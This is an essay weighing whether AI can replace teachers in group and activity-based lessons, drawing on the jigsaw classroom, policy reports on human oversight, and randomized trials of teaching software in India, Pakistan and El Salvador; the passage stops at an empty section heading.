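# Whether AI can replace teachers in group and activity-based lessons

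## Teachers, group activities and the kinds of AI used in classrooms

In an activity-based lesson, students learn mainly by doing something together, such as a discussion, project, experiment or game, rather than by listening or practicing alone. For half a century, designers of artificial intelligence (AI) for schools mostly built programs for one student at one screen, and work on AI for groups is much more recent. Meanwhile, ordinary use of AI has spread, and 37% of lower secondary teachers used it for their work in 2024, according to the OECD (2026), an organization of mostly wealthy countries. A few schools already let software teach the academic subjects and employ adults only to motivate and supervise students. Whether that could work in a lesson where students learn from one another depends a good deal on what the teacher contributes, which is easy to underrate because little of it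 looks like teaching.

### The jigsaw

The jigsaw is a group activity in which each student learns one part of a topic and then teaches it to the others. Elliot Aronson, a social psychologist at the University of Texas, devised it with colleagues in Austin in 1971. The city's schools had just desegregated, and conflict between children of different ethnic groups sometimes turned violent. Aronson thought the ordinary classroom made the conflict worse by having students compete for the teacher's approval. He wanted a lesson in which they could do well only by paying attention to each other.

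The Jigsaw Classroom's *Jigsaw Basics*, a handbook by the method's developers, describes the first attempt at the method. A fifth-grade class was studying biographies of great Americans, and the next was of the newspaper publisher Joseph Pulitzer. The researchers wrote a six-paragraph biography of him, cut it up and gave each child in a six-person group one paragraph. Children with the same paragraph then left their groups and met for ten or fifteen minutes in an "expert group" to check that they understood it and rehearse how to explain it. They then returned to their original groups and taught each other their paragraphs. Finally, each child took a test on Pulitzer's whole life and received an individual score.

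One boy, whom the developers call Carlos, spoke English as a second language and had learned to keep quiet in class because others laughed at him. His teacher had stopped calling on him out of kindness. In the jigsaw he had to speak. He stammered, and the others told him he was dumb. A research assistant who was moving between the groups told them they could say such things if they liked, but it would not teach them about Pulitzer's middle years, and the exam was in about 20 minutes. After several similar episodes over a few days, the children began to ask Carlos questions that helped him explain. Within a couple of weeks they respected him.

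The jigsaw method's developers report that, in their own six-week study in Austin, Black and Hispanic children learned more in jigsaw classes than in competitive ones, while white children did equally well in both. The story of Carlos bears more directly on the teacher's role. Besides the structure of the activity, he needed somebody who was near enough to hear the insults and could find a remark that turned the group back to its task.

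### What a teacher does during a group activity

During a single group activity, a teacher sets the task, forms the groups, notices who is silent or stuck, settles conflicts, decides when to help and when to wait, keeps students safe, and brings the class back together at the end. Researchers call the real-time part of this work orchestration. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) lists pacing, participation and discipline among the things a teacher has to coordinate.

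Teachers do some of the work before the students arrive. Dividing a text into jigsaw pieces takes care, since each piece has to make sense to a student who has not seen the others. A biography is easier to divide this way than a detective story. The Jigsaw Classroom also advises teachers to put about the same number of important facts on every card and to pencil a student's name on each one, because students who choose their own sometimes take the prettiest card or the one with the least writing. The teacher also forms mixed groups and picks a leader for each.

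Once group work starts, an average class has four to six groups talking at the same time, and the teacher walks between them and listens. Silence is hard to interpret, because a quiet student may not have understood the material, may fear ridicule as Carlos did, or may have finished early and lost interest. Mistakes are hard to interpret too. The U.S. Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023) gives the example of three students who make the same mathematics error. One has a vision problem, another misunderstands the concept, and the third has just had a bad time on the playground. A teacher who knows the students will respond differently to each.

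Deciding when to wait may be the least visible part of a teacher's job. Suppose a student complains that Jane is drawing funny pictures instead of listening. The developers of the jigsaw method tell the teacher to ask the group's leader why Jane might be drawing, rather than solve the problem directly. Perhaps the speaker is going too fast for her, or reading the card aloud in a dull voice. The aim is a group that can eventually manage without the teacher, which takes a little longer each time the teacher steps in.

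Teachers need the same kind of judgment to handle conflict. In another of the handbook's examples, Jason calls Sara an idiot for muddling her Civil War battles, and she calls him a creep. The teacher can just remind them of the task, or can stop and ask Jason what he was feeling, which reveals that he is worried about tomorrow's test, and then ask Sara. Awkwardness between boys and girls may also play a part, which the developers suggest a teacher might notice and save for another day. If a student keeps mocking the others, talking may not be enough, and the student may have to leave the group, work alone under close adult supervision, and earn a way back in steps. In experiments with heat or chemicals, students' physical safety is also at stake.

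At the end of the lesson, the teacher has to find out what students now believe, because those who learned from a classmate may have learned the classmate's mistakes. In its teaching guide to the jigsaw, Harvard University suggests holding a whole-class discussion to uncover remaining confusion, and asking the students who were experts on one topic to report on another.

Group work creates these demands because it makes students depend on each other. A student who gets stuck during solo practice loses their own time, but in a six-person jigsaw, where each student teaches the others one part of the topic, the other five miss that part. Teachers find managing group work difficult even without AI. *Exploring Teachers' Perspectives on Using Conversational AI Agents for Group Collaboration* (2026) identifies uneven participation, group conflict and judging each student's contribution as the persistent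 obstacles.

### Four kinds of AI

*Adaptive practice software* chooses each student's next exercise based on the student's earlier answers, with or without a chatbot. Most of it adapts in modest ways. When the U.S. Department of Education surveyed the field in 2023, the two most common adaptations were changing the difficulty and the order of the material.

An *AI tutor* explains, questions and gives feedback to one student at a time. The older kind, called an intelligent tutoring system, compares each step of the student's work with a built-in model of how experts solve that type of problem, and gives feedback where the work differs from the model. Today's AI tutors usually run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to reply in everyday language, so a student can ask about almost anything. The OECD cites several studies in which students using a general-purpose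 chatbot, rather than a tool designed for teaching, produced better work than their peers, but lost that advantage, and sometimes fell behind, in exams without it.

A *group agent* is an AI that listens to several students working together and speaks or writes to the group. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Jigsaw Interactive Agent (JIA)*, a simple example, is a chatbot on a web page that gives a group tips on working together, and hints when the group lacks information it needs to finish the jigsaw. Another group agent, Phoenix, talks aloud and plays a student slightly ahead of the others. In *From learning optimization to learner flourishing*, D'Mello, Biddy and colleagues describe such agents as a break from the field's long habit of improving one student's performance at a time. They want the AI to help teachers run collaborative classrooms, not to replace them.

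*Tools that only the teacher sees* do not intervene in the students' conversation. *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI gathers data from the classroom and turns it into information for the teacher, who combines it with their own observations and decides what to do. The information usually appears on a dashboard, a screen that might show which groups have stopped making progress.

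These kinds of AI would be used differently in a jigsaw lesson. Adaptive practice software would be of little use, except perhaps for drilling vocabulary beforehand. An AI tutor could help a weak reader prepare a paragraph. A group agent would join the discussion while the students teach each other, and a teacher-only tool might suggest which table the teacher should visit next.

### Substitute and complement

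A substitute is AI or software that takes over time or tasks a teacher would otherwise have covered. A complement is AI or software that is added to teaching or makes the teacher's work more effective. The terms describe how a school uses a product, so the same product can be either.

A mathematics program that students use for forty minutes a week is a complement if they use it at home and their lessons go on as before, but a substitute if the school cuts forty minutes of teaching to make room for it. Often the case is mixed. The U.S. Department of Education describes classrooms where a tutoring system handles problem practice while the teacher works with small groups. The software may be standing in for the teacher for the students at the screens, while giving those in the small group more of the teacher's attention. Classifying the software therefore requires knowing whose time it displaces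 and what that person does with the time instead.

Cukurova and colleagues instead classify uses of AI by how much control the teacher keeps. In their terms, replacement means that AI carries out teaching tasks with little or no oversight from a teacher, and complementarity means that AI supports a teacher who stays in active control. In a third category, augmentation, much is automated, but the teacher keeps a high degree of control and becomes more competent through working with the AI. A program can substitute for a teacher's time even when the teacher keeps control of it, for example by filling half the lesson with exercises the teacher chose.

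### Human in the loop

"Human in the loop" means that a person can approve, change or stop what the AI does before or while it affects students. People use the phrase loosely for at least three different jobs.

The teacher may *approve each output in advance*, so that no hint reaches a student without approval. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in this position to a gate, because nothing comes out unless that person acts. This is the strongest form of control and the slowest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people start rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve. In a live discussion, a hint that waits two minutes for approval may also arrive after the students have moved on.

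The teacher may instead *watch and step in*. The AI's output then goes straight to the students unless the teacher intervenes, a role Baum and Laux compare to a switch. This keeps the conversation moving, but it relies on the teacher staying alert, and attention tends to fade. A teacher listening to one table also cannot watch five others.

Someone may instead *review afterwards*. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors at Saarland University in Germany who read anonymized logs of an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week. Such comments can improve what the AI tells students later, but they come too late for a student who has already had a bad answer, so by the definition above the reviewer is in the loop only for future students.

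Baum and Laux would reserve "in the loop" for the first of these jobs and call the other two "on the loop". They also describe a person who sets limits before the system runs. A teacher who writes the AI's instructions the evening before a lesson does this. Most schools would presumably combine several of these roles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends choosing among them according to the stakes, with advance approval where vulnerable people are involved. Children seem to qualify, but their group discussions move too fast for advance approval.

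The phrase "humans in the loop" has a long history in debates about autonomous weapons. It entered education policy prominently in May 2023 with a U.S. Department of Education report, which the trade news site MeriTalk described as the first from a federal office on AI in teaching and learning. The report's first recommendation was to keep humans in the loop, and it firmly rejected the idea that AI could replace teachers. *AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning*, a short department handout on the report, compared the desired future to an electric bike, on which the rider steers and the motor multiplies the effort, and contrasted it with a robot vacuum.

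The department wanted teachers in the loop when making moment-to-moment decisions in class, planning and reflecting on lessons, and choosing and evaluating the technology. That leaves open whether a teacher must see a chatbot's reply before a student does. Diebold (2023), in *The Department of Education Shouldn't Treat Human in the Loop*, thought it a mistake to call for human oversight of every application. The report never had the force of law. In March 2025 the Trump administration abolished the office that produced it, as Langreo and Prothero (2025) reported in *The Ed. Dept. Axed Its Office of Ed Tech*, and the office's publications went offline with it, according to K-12 Dive. Legal duties of oversight now come from other sources, including the European Union's AI Act.

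### Randomized trials and standard deviations

The best evidence on whether any of this helps students comes from randomized trials, in which researchers assign students, classes or schools to conditions by chance. When schools decide for themselves whether to try AI, those that do may simply have keener teachers, which would make the AI look more effective than it is. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and researchers can estimate how much of the result chance might explain. In studies of group work, it often makes sense to assign whole classes because students in the same room affect each other.

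Trials report effects on test scores in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. A gain of 0.2 SD moves an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. Using SD lets readers compare trials that used different tests, but it doesn't show what the comparison group was doing. One trial might add an AI tutor to ordinary lessons, and another might replace those lessons with the tutor. If both found a gain of 0.2 SD, only the second would be evidence on whether the tutor can replace the lessons.

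## The arguments for replacing teachers with AI and for keeping them

People who favor replacing teachers usually want software to take over academic instruction while adults stay in other roles. Their opponents argue that the adult in the room should be a teacher. Both sides mix predictions about what AI can do with beliefs about what school is for, and trials can test only the predictions.

### Teachers are scarce

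The world will need 50 million additional teachers by 2030, according to an October 2026 joint message from UNESCO (the United Nations education agency) and three other organizations. Of these, 44 million are for primary and secondary schools and 6 million for pre-primary, according to Xinhua's *Global demand for additional teachers projected at 50 mln by 2030* (2026). Teacher Task Force and UNESCO's *Global Report on Teachers* puts the need in sub-Saharan Africa alone at 15 million additional teachers.

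Software costs little to copy, so it seems able to reach children who won't get a teacher in time. In *Bullshit universities*, a philosophical attack on automated teaching, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) count wider access among the "morally admirable" reasons for enthusiasm about AI, and cite Sal Khan, founder of the online learning charity Khan Academy, among those who hope for it. Khan's hope is for access, and it supports replacing teachers only if software can do the missing teachers' job.

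Few people dispute the teacher shortage. The usual reply is that it comes from the way countries treat teachers. In *实现教育2030目标需新增5000万名教师*, a *China Education Daily* summary of UNESCO's latest brief, 穆 (2026) reports that 58% of the additional teachers needed would replace people leaving the profession. In about two-fifths of the 68 countries analyzed, teachers earn less than similarly qualified professionals. They spend an average of 19 hours a week in class but work about 60. The National's *More than 40 million extra teachers needed worldwide by 2030, Unesco warns* (2025) adds that the share of primary teachers leaving each year rose from 4.6% to 9% between 2015 and 2022.

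Better pay and shorter hours would therefore help a lot but would not close the gap. Even if nobody left, the remaining 42% would still come to about 21 million teachers. Lack of internet access also limits what software can do. A third of humanity is offline, according to UNESCO's *AI and the future of education*, and that third presumably includes many of the children without teachers.

Sparrow and Flenady admit that it is difficult to decide whether it is right to offer poor children a worse education because they would otherwise get none. They point out that open textbooks, correspondence courses and local investment in education could also widen access. The scarcity argument gives little reason to replace teachers in a school that already has one for every class.

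### Good teaching is hard to copy

Carl Hendrick, a senior learning scientist at Alpha School, makes a case that applies to rich countries too. Alpha School is a network of American private schools where software teaches the academic subjects. In Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*, Hendrick argues that teachers vary enormously in quality, often more within a school than between schools, and that patients would not accept such variation among doctors. A school cannot put its best teacher in every classroom, but a company can improve its software everywhere at once when new research comes out. The software also gives feedback faster than a teacher with a pile of marking.

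Comparing software with the teaching most children get is fairer than comparing it with an excellent teacher, but the case for replacing teachers still needs evidence that the software teaches at least as well as an ordinary one. Gerald LeTendre, an education policy researcher at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that good tutoring differs from good teaching, and that no evidence shows a pure AI tutor achieving everything that studying in a classroom does. Greg Kestin, a Harvard researcher whose trial of an AI tutor had favorable results, worries about "brittle knowledge", which students can use only in conditions like those in which they learned it.

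Errors in AI lessons also spread to every classroom at once, whereas a bad human teacher harms one class at a time, though this may continue for thirty years. The news site 404 Media reported in 2026 that some of Alpha's lessons were faulty, and a former employee said the company treated students like guinea pigs.

Hendrick's premise that teaching quality is uneven is probably truer of group work than of other teaching, because teachers find groups hard to manage. But the software Hendrick describes teaches one child at a time. A weak teacher's badly run discussion is a reason to want help with discussions, which a better mathematics tutor would not provide.

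### Software is patient, and students may feel less judged

A student can ask a chatbot the same question five times without worrying about looking stupid. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship*, an essay in defense of teachers, concedes that an AI tutor may be better for a student who is too embarrassed to raise a controversial idea with a judgmental teacher. Researchers in Singapore have tested on a small scale whether students feel this way.

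Victor Lim Fei, Yee Jia'en and Jerrold Quek describe their experiment in Nanyang Technological University's *What our body’s response reveals about AI in the classroom* (2025). Thirty graduate students had 25 minutes to brainstorm for a piece of academic writing, either with a human teacher or with a chatbot that asked them Socratic questions. They wore sensors that recorded heart rate, skin temperature and slight changes in sweating, and filled in questionnaires about their mood before and after.

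Both groups ended in a better mood, but the group with the teacher improved more. The abstract of *Moods, Bots, and Bodies* also reports increased stress and discouragement in the chatbot group. When the researchers added up each student's readings over the whole session, the chatbot group showed more cardiovascular activation. Higher pulse totals were associated with worse moods, and higher skin temperature totals with better ones. The groups did not differ in how their readings changed during the session.

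The essay outlines were about equally good on average, but some students who used the chatbot excelled while others handed in markedly weaker work. The researchers suspect that students who were good at managing their own learning got more out of the chatbot's questions.

A month later, in focus groups, students who had worked with the teacher could still recall a piece of advice, some encouraging words or a personal anecdote. Most of the chatbot group struggled to remember any of the conversation. Yet several said they had preferred the chatbot because they felt less judged and could say what they thought without worrying whether it was right. The chat logs fit this account, since students used fewer polite phrases with the chatbot and wrote more about the topic.

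A study of 30 graduate students is too small to support strong conclusions. One teacher gave individual consultations to 15 students, so the vivid memories may have had a lot to do with that teacher's manner. A Hong Kong experiment was also more favorable to AI. HKUST's *AI matches human teachers* reports that 57 university students were randomly assigned to talk for about ten minutes with a human instructor, with an AI that had the instructor's face and voice, or with nobody. All of them then watched the same 14-minute lecture in a brain scanner. Talking with either the instructor or the AI improved learning. The human instructor had an advantage in attention, since students who had met the instructor followed the instructor's gaze more closely during the lecture, according to HKUST's *Can an AI ‘Warm-Up’ Match the Power of a Real Classroom?*.

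Neither experiment involved children or group work. In a group, students mostly fear the judgment of their classmates, as Carlos did in the first jigsaw class in Austin. A chatbot could have let him rehearse his paragraph in private, but he would still have had to say it to the other five students in his group to win their respect.

### Handing over instruction frees adults for human contact

Hollis Robbins, an American university administrator, proposes that AI deliver all undergraduate general education courses. According to Western University's summary of the plan, software would present the content, propose projects and assess them, while some teachers would stay on as mentors who guide students through the system. Software-led schools promise a similar arrangement and employ adults called guides, who motivate and supervise students but do not teach the academic subjects.

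The promise depends partly on the saved time going to students, which a school can check. Kester Brewin told a House of Commons committee in July 2026 that he had heard from colleagues about schools where AI had cut the marking load and teachers had responded by setting more assessments. Brewin called this "completely bonkers" and blamed a culture in which schools collect data to impress senior leaders. This is one witness's secondhand account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it illustrates how easily saved time can go to other work.

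The case for replacing teachers with AI also depends on the claim that a school can separate instruction from the relationship between teacher and student. Armand Doucet, a Canadian teacher and vice-principal, argues that it cannot. In *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education*, a report for Education International, the world federation of teaching unions, Doucet (2026) says teachers rely on this relationship to notice misunderstanding, read emotion and adjust the pace. On this view, teachers get to know children largely by teaching them.

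The jigsaw example supports Doucet on this point. The research assistant helped Carlos by making a remark about the lesson itself. A mentor who did not know the lesson could have told the children to be kind, but that would probably have helped less.

### Students work for people they know

Western University's essay argues for keeping teachers because education is a social relationship. Students try harder because a teacher expects something of them and will be pleased or disappointed. Nobody, the essay says, will work to make an "Assessment and Feedback Service" proud of them. It gives abandoned online coding courses as an example of education without the people.

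The argument combines a factual premise about motivation with the philosophical premise that software doesn't expect or respect anything. Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs about the source matter. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who rated identical messages as more empathic when they thought a human had written them. Some were willing to wait longer for a human's reply. Better AI writing would not remove that difference, because the words were already the same.

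However, Nanyang's chatbot users reported feeling more motivated and engaged after the session, though less so than the teacher's students, and the Hong Kong students learned more after talking to an instructor they knew to be an AI. In an activity-based lesson, classmates' expectations also motivate students, as when five classmates need one student's paragraph for a test. So this argument may be weaker for a well-designed group activity than for a child alone at a screen.

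### School teaches children to live with others

Doucet's report adopts three purposes of education distinguished by Gert Biesta, a philosopher of education. Qualification gives students knowledge and skills. Socialization brings them into a society and its ways of living. Subjectification, Biesta's term, means becoming a person who can think, judge and take responsibility independently. Doucet argues that most educational AI deals with a narrow part of qualification. A school that judges itself by what the software measures could therefore improve its results while neglecting socialization and subjectification.

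The claim that software crowds out these purposes is factual, unlike the value judgment that they matter. Brewin gave the committee the example of children in front of Chromebooks who were no longer a class, only individuals working through an algorithmic system. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a subtler loss. First-year students who texted with a person were more likely to offer support in return than those who texted with a chatbot. One of the researchers said that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back", which is almost all that students do in the jigsaw.

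The best reply to the case for keeping teachers is that children learn to live with others from other children, so a school could teach mathematics by software in the morning and run group activities in the afternoon, as Alpha does. This is a fairly good argument for automating solo practice, but it doesn't show that group activities can do without a teacher, because somebody still has to run them.

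In *The future of education in the impulse society*, Biesta calls the vision of students on personal learning paths with teachers as facilitators "misguided and ultimately uneducational". He sees school as time that society sets free from economic and social demands, so he thinks a system that helps each student adapt efficiently to those demands has the wrong goal, however well it works.

### Someone must hold authority and a duty of care

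When a student mocks another or reaches across a flame, someone must have the authority to stop it and be accountable for what happens. Few people would give that job to software, but a guide could do it, because it requires a responsible adult and not necessarily a teacher. By itself, the duty of care supports keeping an adult in the room, but that adult needs to know chemistry only where safety depends on it.

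A stronger version of the case for keeping teachers concerns responsibility for what students come to believe. Sparrow and Flenady argue that telling someone something is an act a person can be held to account for, as when we blame people for lying or speaking carelessly. A machine cannot be blamed, so on their view it cannot really tell a student anything, although a reliable machine's output can still be evidence, as wet umbrellas are evidence of rain. Jarmy (2025), in *Why have a human teacher?*, similarly places responsibility for knowledge at the core of teaching, arguing that teachers answer for what they believe and teach, and help young people become responsible in turn.

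One objection is that students learn from books without meeting anyone. Sparrow and Flenady answer that an author chose a book's words and takes responsibility for them, whereas an AI's designers may never see what it produces. They accept that the designers bear some responsibility, but a company that tests and sells an AI tutor should arguably bear more than they allow.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, responded to an interview with Biesta that presents an understanding of duty as uniquely human. Downes finds it unclear whether duties come from reason, as Kant thought, or from some special sense. If they come from reason, a machine that reasons might have them too.

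Jigsaw lessons raise the practical question of who is responsible for errors, because the children teach each other. Nobody would hold a child fully responsible for teaching the others something false about Pulitzer. The arrangement is acceptable partly because a teacher checks what the children learned and answers for it. If an AI replaced the teacher, the children would rely on one another and on a machine, and no one in the room would answer for the content.

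### Teaching rests on judgment about particular children

Doucet describes teaching as deciding what a particular student most needs at a given moment. Doucet warns that AI-written lesson plans can be "curriculum-shaped objects", which have headings and timings but are not based on knowledge of the class. Teachers in underfunded schools have the least time to correct such plans.

Stanford HAI's *Language Models in the Classroom* (2025), by the instructors and students of a Stanford course on language technology for teachers, treats feedback, lesson planning and assessment as personal acts that depend on context. A chatbot built on transcripts misses tone, gesture and gaze. A young or multilingual child may explain an idea by drawing it, and a program that analyzes only words could wrongly classify the child as not reasoning. The course therefore adopted the principle that AI should reach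 students through their teachers.

Much of this objection depends on what AI systems can currently do, which can change. Part of it would no longer apply to a system that could see a child's drawing and hear the child's tone of voice. Human teachers also don't always know what a child needs, especially during group work.

### "Cannot yet" and "should not"

Some of these last arguments are based on what AI cannot do yet, so newer models may prove them wrong. Others are based on the judgment that AI should not do this work, which a person might reject but a more capable model could not disprove.

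In 2018 Neil Selwyn, a sociologist of education at Monash University in Australia, published an essay titled *Six reasons AI technology will never take over from human teachers*. A year later, as Sparrow and Flenady note, he accepted that computers can replace teachers but argued that they should not. The later position is much easier to defend, because anyone who defends teachers by listing what AI gets wrong has to shorten the list with every release. The Nanyang researchers wrote in 2025 that AI struggled to give students the sense of safety a teacher does, but that the gap might be closing.

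Official statements often blur the difference between saying that AI cannot replace teachers and saying that it should not. The Teacher Task Force is an international alliance that works with UNESCO. Its paper *Promoting and protecting teacher agency in the age of artificial intelligence* calls teaching a deeply human act rooted in empathy, judgment and relationship that "AI cannot replicate". It also asks governments to commit themselves to the irreplaceability of teachers. Governments would not need to make that commitment if replacing teachers were impossible, so the alliance is asking them to promise not to do it.

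People value the same message less when they think a machine wrote it. A better model would still be a machine, but children who grow up with chatbots may react differently, so a school should not treat this reaction as permanent.

The argument for replacing teachers also depends on a value judgment. Even if software were proven to raise test scores, replacement would be justified only if the gains, in scores or anything else, mattered more than what the school gave up. Hendrick bases his case on children's right to good instruction. That is a serious moral claim, but a school can accept it and still believe that teachers provide more than instruction.

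### Whether AI that supports teachers ends up replacing them

Most institutions think AI should complement teachers by making them more effective, not replace them. Teacher Task Force and the teaching unions take this position. Two libertarian writers, Huddleston and Gardner (2026), also take it in *AI Won't Replace Great Teachers*, and they expect the best teachers to be those who learn to use AI well. China's education ministry agrees. In the *People's Daily* (人民日报) article *AI时代，老师为何不可替代* (2026), a ministry official says that AI cannot replace teachers however powerful it becomes. People with such different politics can agree partly because the position doesn't specify what counts as supporting teachers.

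Sparrow and Flenady call the talk of AI helpers "a Trojan Horse to bring about full automation of education". They argue that if a machine can do part of a teacher's job more cheaply, schools will eventually stop paying a person to do it, whatever anyone intended. Human checking will not prevent this, because people who supervise a mostly reliable machine come to trust it too much (automation bias). A teacher whose AI usually marks well will stop reading the essays but will still be blamed for its mistakes. Sparrow and Flenady write about universities but expect their argument to apply to schools.

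Other critics expect teachers to keep their jobs but lose the interesting parts of the work. Selwyn's *Six reasons AI technology will never take over from human teachers* (2018) describes a future in which schools might still need facilitators and technicians but see less reason to pay for experts. A blog post on the site of NEPC, an American education policy center, argues that if AI plans, presents and assesses, the human who remains looks more like a classroom assistant. *The ex-machination of teacher education* (2026), a study of how officials and the media discuss AI, finds a program to turn teachers into "techno-pedagogues and ethical gatekeepers".

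Early signs point to the second outcome. Doucet cites research by the Alberta Teachers' Association in which teachers reported doing less original planning and more reviewing and fixing of AI output. A commentary from Nanyang Technological University (2026) calls the hidden work that digital tools create "metawork", which includes redesigning tasks and checking that students wrote their own work.

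The two predictions are in tension. Sparrow and Flenady themselves think people exaggerate how much labor computers save, because computers also create new chores, and schools still need staff to do them. Cost also depends on decisions that governments and unions can influence. But either outcome would leave students with less of the teacher's attention, and a school can check for that without knowing which prediction is right.

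In the *People's Daily* article, Wang Shuaiguo, who directs Tsinghua University's online education center, proposes judging AI by whether the time it saves goes back to students and whether they learn more deeply as a result. For group lessons, a school could compare how many minutes the teacher spends with the groups before and after it introduces AI, and also count any minutes spent at a dashboard. It should also check whether teachers who leave are replaced, because a school that leaves a vacancy unfilled has cut a job without dismissing anyone and may still describe its AI as support.

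## What happened when software took over lesson time

Economists began testing whether software could take over part of a teacher's day almost two decades before schools had ChatGPT. The programs offered exercises or short videos, and none could hold a conversation. The results are outdated as evidence about technology, but the study designs are still useful because several researchers varied what the software replaced or which adult was in the room, which let them separate the teacher's contribution from the software's.

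How to interpret a trial of teaching software depends partly on what the software replaced, which might be a good lesson, a bad one or an afternoon at home. *Disrupting Education* (2016) describes an after-school program in Delhi that gave students 45 minutes of adaptive practice software and 45 minutes with a teaching assistant in a group of 12 to 15, six days a week. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) recounts that students who were offered a place gained 0.23 SD in one subject and 0.37 SD in the other within four and a half months. But the program added up to nine hours of instruction a week, half of it with a person, so the gains cannot show whether software can replace a lesson.

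### The same program during school and after it

Gyan Shala is an Indian non-profit that runs low-cost schools for poor families in Gujarat. In the 2004–05 school year, it began giving some of its second and third graders a mathematics program on donated second-hand computers. Two children shared each screen, one using the keyboard and the other the mouse. The exercises roughly followed the day's lesson and did not adjust to each child. The teacher only had to switch on the computers and send the children over in batches of eight.

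Gyan Shala had meant the children to use the program outside lesson time, but its administrators in two areas ran it during school instead. Children there lost about an hour of normal lessons in a three-hour day. The following year, in two more urban areas, children used it before or after their normal classes. *Complement or Substitute?* (Linden, 2008) used this change of plan to compare the two arrangements. In both years a lottery decided which schools got the program, and the study covered 60 schools and 2,156 students.

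Children who used the program in place of lessons scored 0.57 SD lower in mathematics than children in schools without it, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 28th. Weak and strong students lost about equally. Children who used it outside school hours scored 0.28 SD higher. The loss could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to more than 1 SD, and the after-school effect anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.6 SD. The after-school gain is statistically significant under one standard method but not under another. The evidence is firmer for the third of children with the lowest starting scores, who gained 0.47 SD.

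The two versions also ran in different places and years, and the after-school version lasted a full year while the in-school version lasted about half a year. Schools were not randomly assigned to a version, so the gap in results may not be due to timing alone. About a third of the children in the in-school year missed the final test, although similar kinds of children were missing from both groups.

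Gyan Shala's teachers were local women who needed only to have passed tenth grade. They taught from a script that set out the day in 15-minute blocks. In an earlier test, its third graders had outscored public school students in a nearby city, including those a year ahead of them, in almost every topic. Linden warns that the children might have done as well elsewhere, but the software still replaced lessons in which children seemed to learn a lot. Linden advises asking how well a program works compared with what students would otherwise be doing.

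### Videos for the teacher, tablets for the student

In 2016–17, the government of Punjab, Pakistan, tried two ways of bringing expert teaching into its middle schools. *Engaging Teachers with Technology Increased Achievement, Bypassing Teachers Did Not* (Beg, Halim and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of each.

In 30 schools, eighth-grade mathematics and science teachers received a tablet loaded with short videos and a large screen above the blackboard to show them on. The videos averaged nine minutes and came with a few multiple-choice questions. Teachers had two days of training and chose which videos to show. The average school played roughly 11 hours of video over about four months. Students' scores rose by 0.30 SD compared with students in 29 schools without the program, and by 0.27 SD on the province's own mathematics and science exams.

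In 19 other schools, sixth graders each received a tablet with similar videos, which they could watch in class or at home. Their science teachers also had tablets but could not show a video to the whole class. After about three months, these students scored 0.43 SD lower than students in 52 comparison schools, a loss of nearly everything a student would normally learn in that time. The tablets cost about $131 per student, compared with $9 for the classroom screens.

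Beg and colleagues think the screens worked because teachers learned from them. A teacher who watched a video with the class could see what held the students' attention, check their answers to the questions and copy the presenter's methods for the rest of the lesson. Scores rose more in schools with a less experienced teacher, which fits this account because those teachers had more to learn. Teachers also came to school slightly more often, but not enough to explain the result.

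A simpler possible explanation for the harm done by the tablets is that students could also use them for games and films, and many had parents who were poorly placed to help with schoolwork. About 40% of mothers in the study had no formal schooling. The tablet group still had teachers in the room, so "bypassing" in the paper's title means that the material reached students directly rather than through the teacher. The trials also involved different grades and schools. They are stronger evidence for giving teachers good material than for any particular explanation of why the tablets failed.

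### When software did better than the teacher

*The Relative Effectiveness of Teachers and Learning Software* (Büchel, Jakob and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 198 classes in grades three to six in Morazán, a poor rural district in El Salvador. Some classes were offered two extra 90-minute mathematics lessons a week for six months. A lottery assigned each of these classes to a teacher without software, software with a supervisor, or software with a teacher.

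The software was an offline version of Khan Academy's free videos and exercises. Each child had a laptop and followed a plan chosen with a placement test. Supervisors had no teaching qualification, and the researchers told them not to help with the mathematics. The teachers were certified and taught both kinds of lesson. All the extra lessons also included some games, so the children with a supervisor didn't spend the whole lesson at a screen.

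Every version added the same amount of time, so the design directly compares software with a teacher in the same slot. The table gives the average gains relative to classes in schools outside the program, the estimates for a large class, and the cost.

| Extra lessons | Average gain | Gain in a class of 27 | Cost per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher without software | 0.15 SD | −0.01 SD | $44 |
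| Software with a supervisor | 0.21 SD | 0.17 SD | $43 |
| Software with a teacher | 0.24 SD | 0.14 SD | $56 |

The differences between the versions are less certain than the gains. If supervised software and teacher-led lessons were equally good, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one in the table about 24% of the time. For software with a teacher compared with a teacher alone, the figure is about 10%. Software with a teacher beat software with a supervisor by only 0.02 SD, which could easily be chance. So the software did about as well as the teachers and probably a little better, and having a qualified teacher in the room made little difference to its results.

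Büchel and colleagues then gave the teachers a mathematics test based on the primary school curriculum. The teachers hired for the trial answered 75% of the second- and third-grade questions correctly, but only 54% of the sixth-grade ones. The district's regular teachers scored 56% and 30%. Teacher-led lessons helped least in the higher grades, where the teachers' knowledge was weakest. The researchers roughly estimated that a teacher would have needed to score 88% on the test to match the supervised software, a score that only about one in ten regular teachers reached.

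In the participating schools, even classes that got no extra lessons scored 0.14 SD higher than classes in other schools. The researchers think this is most likely because children passed on what they had learned, or their enthusiasm, to friends in other classes. But they could not rule out that students in participating schools tried harder on the test. If so, the true gains from the software would be roughly half as large, and the teacher-led lessons would have achieved almost nothing.

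### How the three results fit together

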